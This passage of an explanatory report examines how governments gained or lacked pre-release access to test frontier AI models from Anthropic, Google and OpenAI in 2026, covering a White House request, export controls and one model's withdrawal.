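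There is no such evidence for Anthropic. Its online summary for Opus 5.5 mentions no government test, but the model came out on 22 September, before the reversal. Fable 5.2 is more informative because it launched on 9 November, four weeks after Narayan's announcement, and was the most capable model Anthropic had released. No public statement names a government tester for it. The institute may have tested it without either side saying so, or Anthropic may still have been withholding its strongest models.

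The White House request probably prevented few of the institute's tests. Only one Anthropic model in the wide count, Sonnet 5.5, came out between the two newspaper reports, on 28 September, and the institute has no confirmed test of any Sonnet model from 2026. Losing a test of Opus 5.5 would be more serious, if the White House had made its request before that model's launch.

### Who decided

In all four disputes, testers depended on someone else's consent for access. Google chose when to give the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic chose not to give it Mythos 5.1. For at least 17 days that autumn, access to both American companies' new models also depended on the White House. The institute had no right to see any of these models, despite its budget, staff and record of finding serious problems.

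The US government had more power, but not because of testing. It used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI complied with a request soon afterwards. No published test result determined whether or when any of these models came out. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while British testers were still making progress against its safeguards, and the US government withdrew it because of a private company's report. GPT-5.6 comes closest to an exception, because officials may have learned of its hacking ability from their preview and asked for the limited launch as a result. If so, early access delayed a release, but nobody outside the government and OpenAI can check what the officials found.

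These interventions were also possible only because customers used the models through the developers' own services or those of a few cloud companies. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the directive, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.
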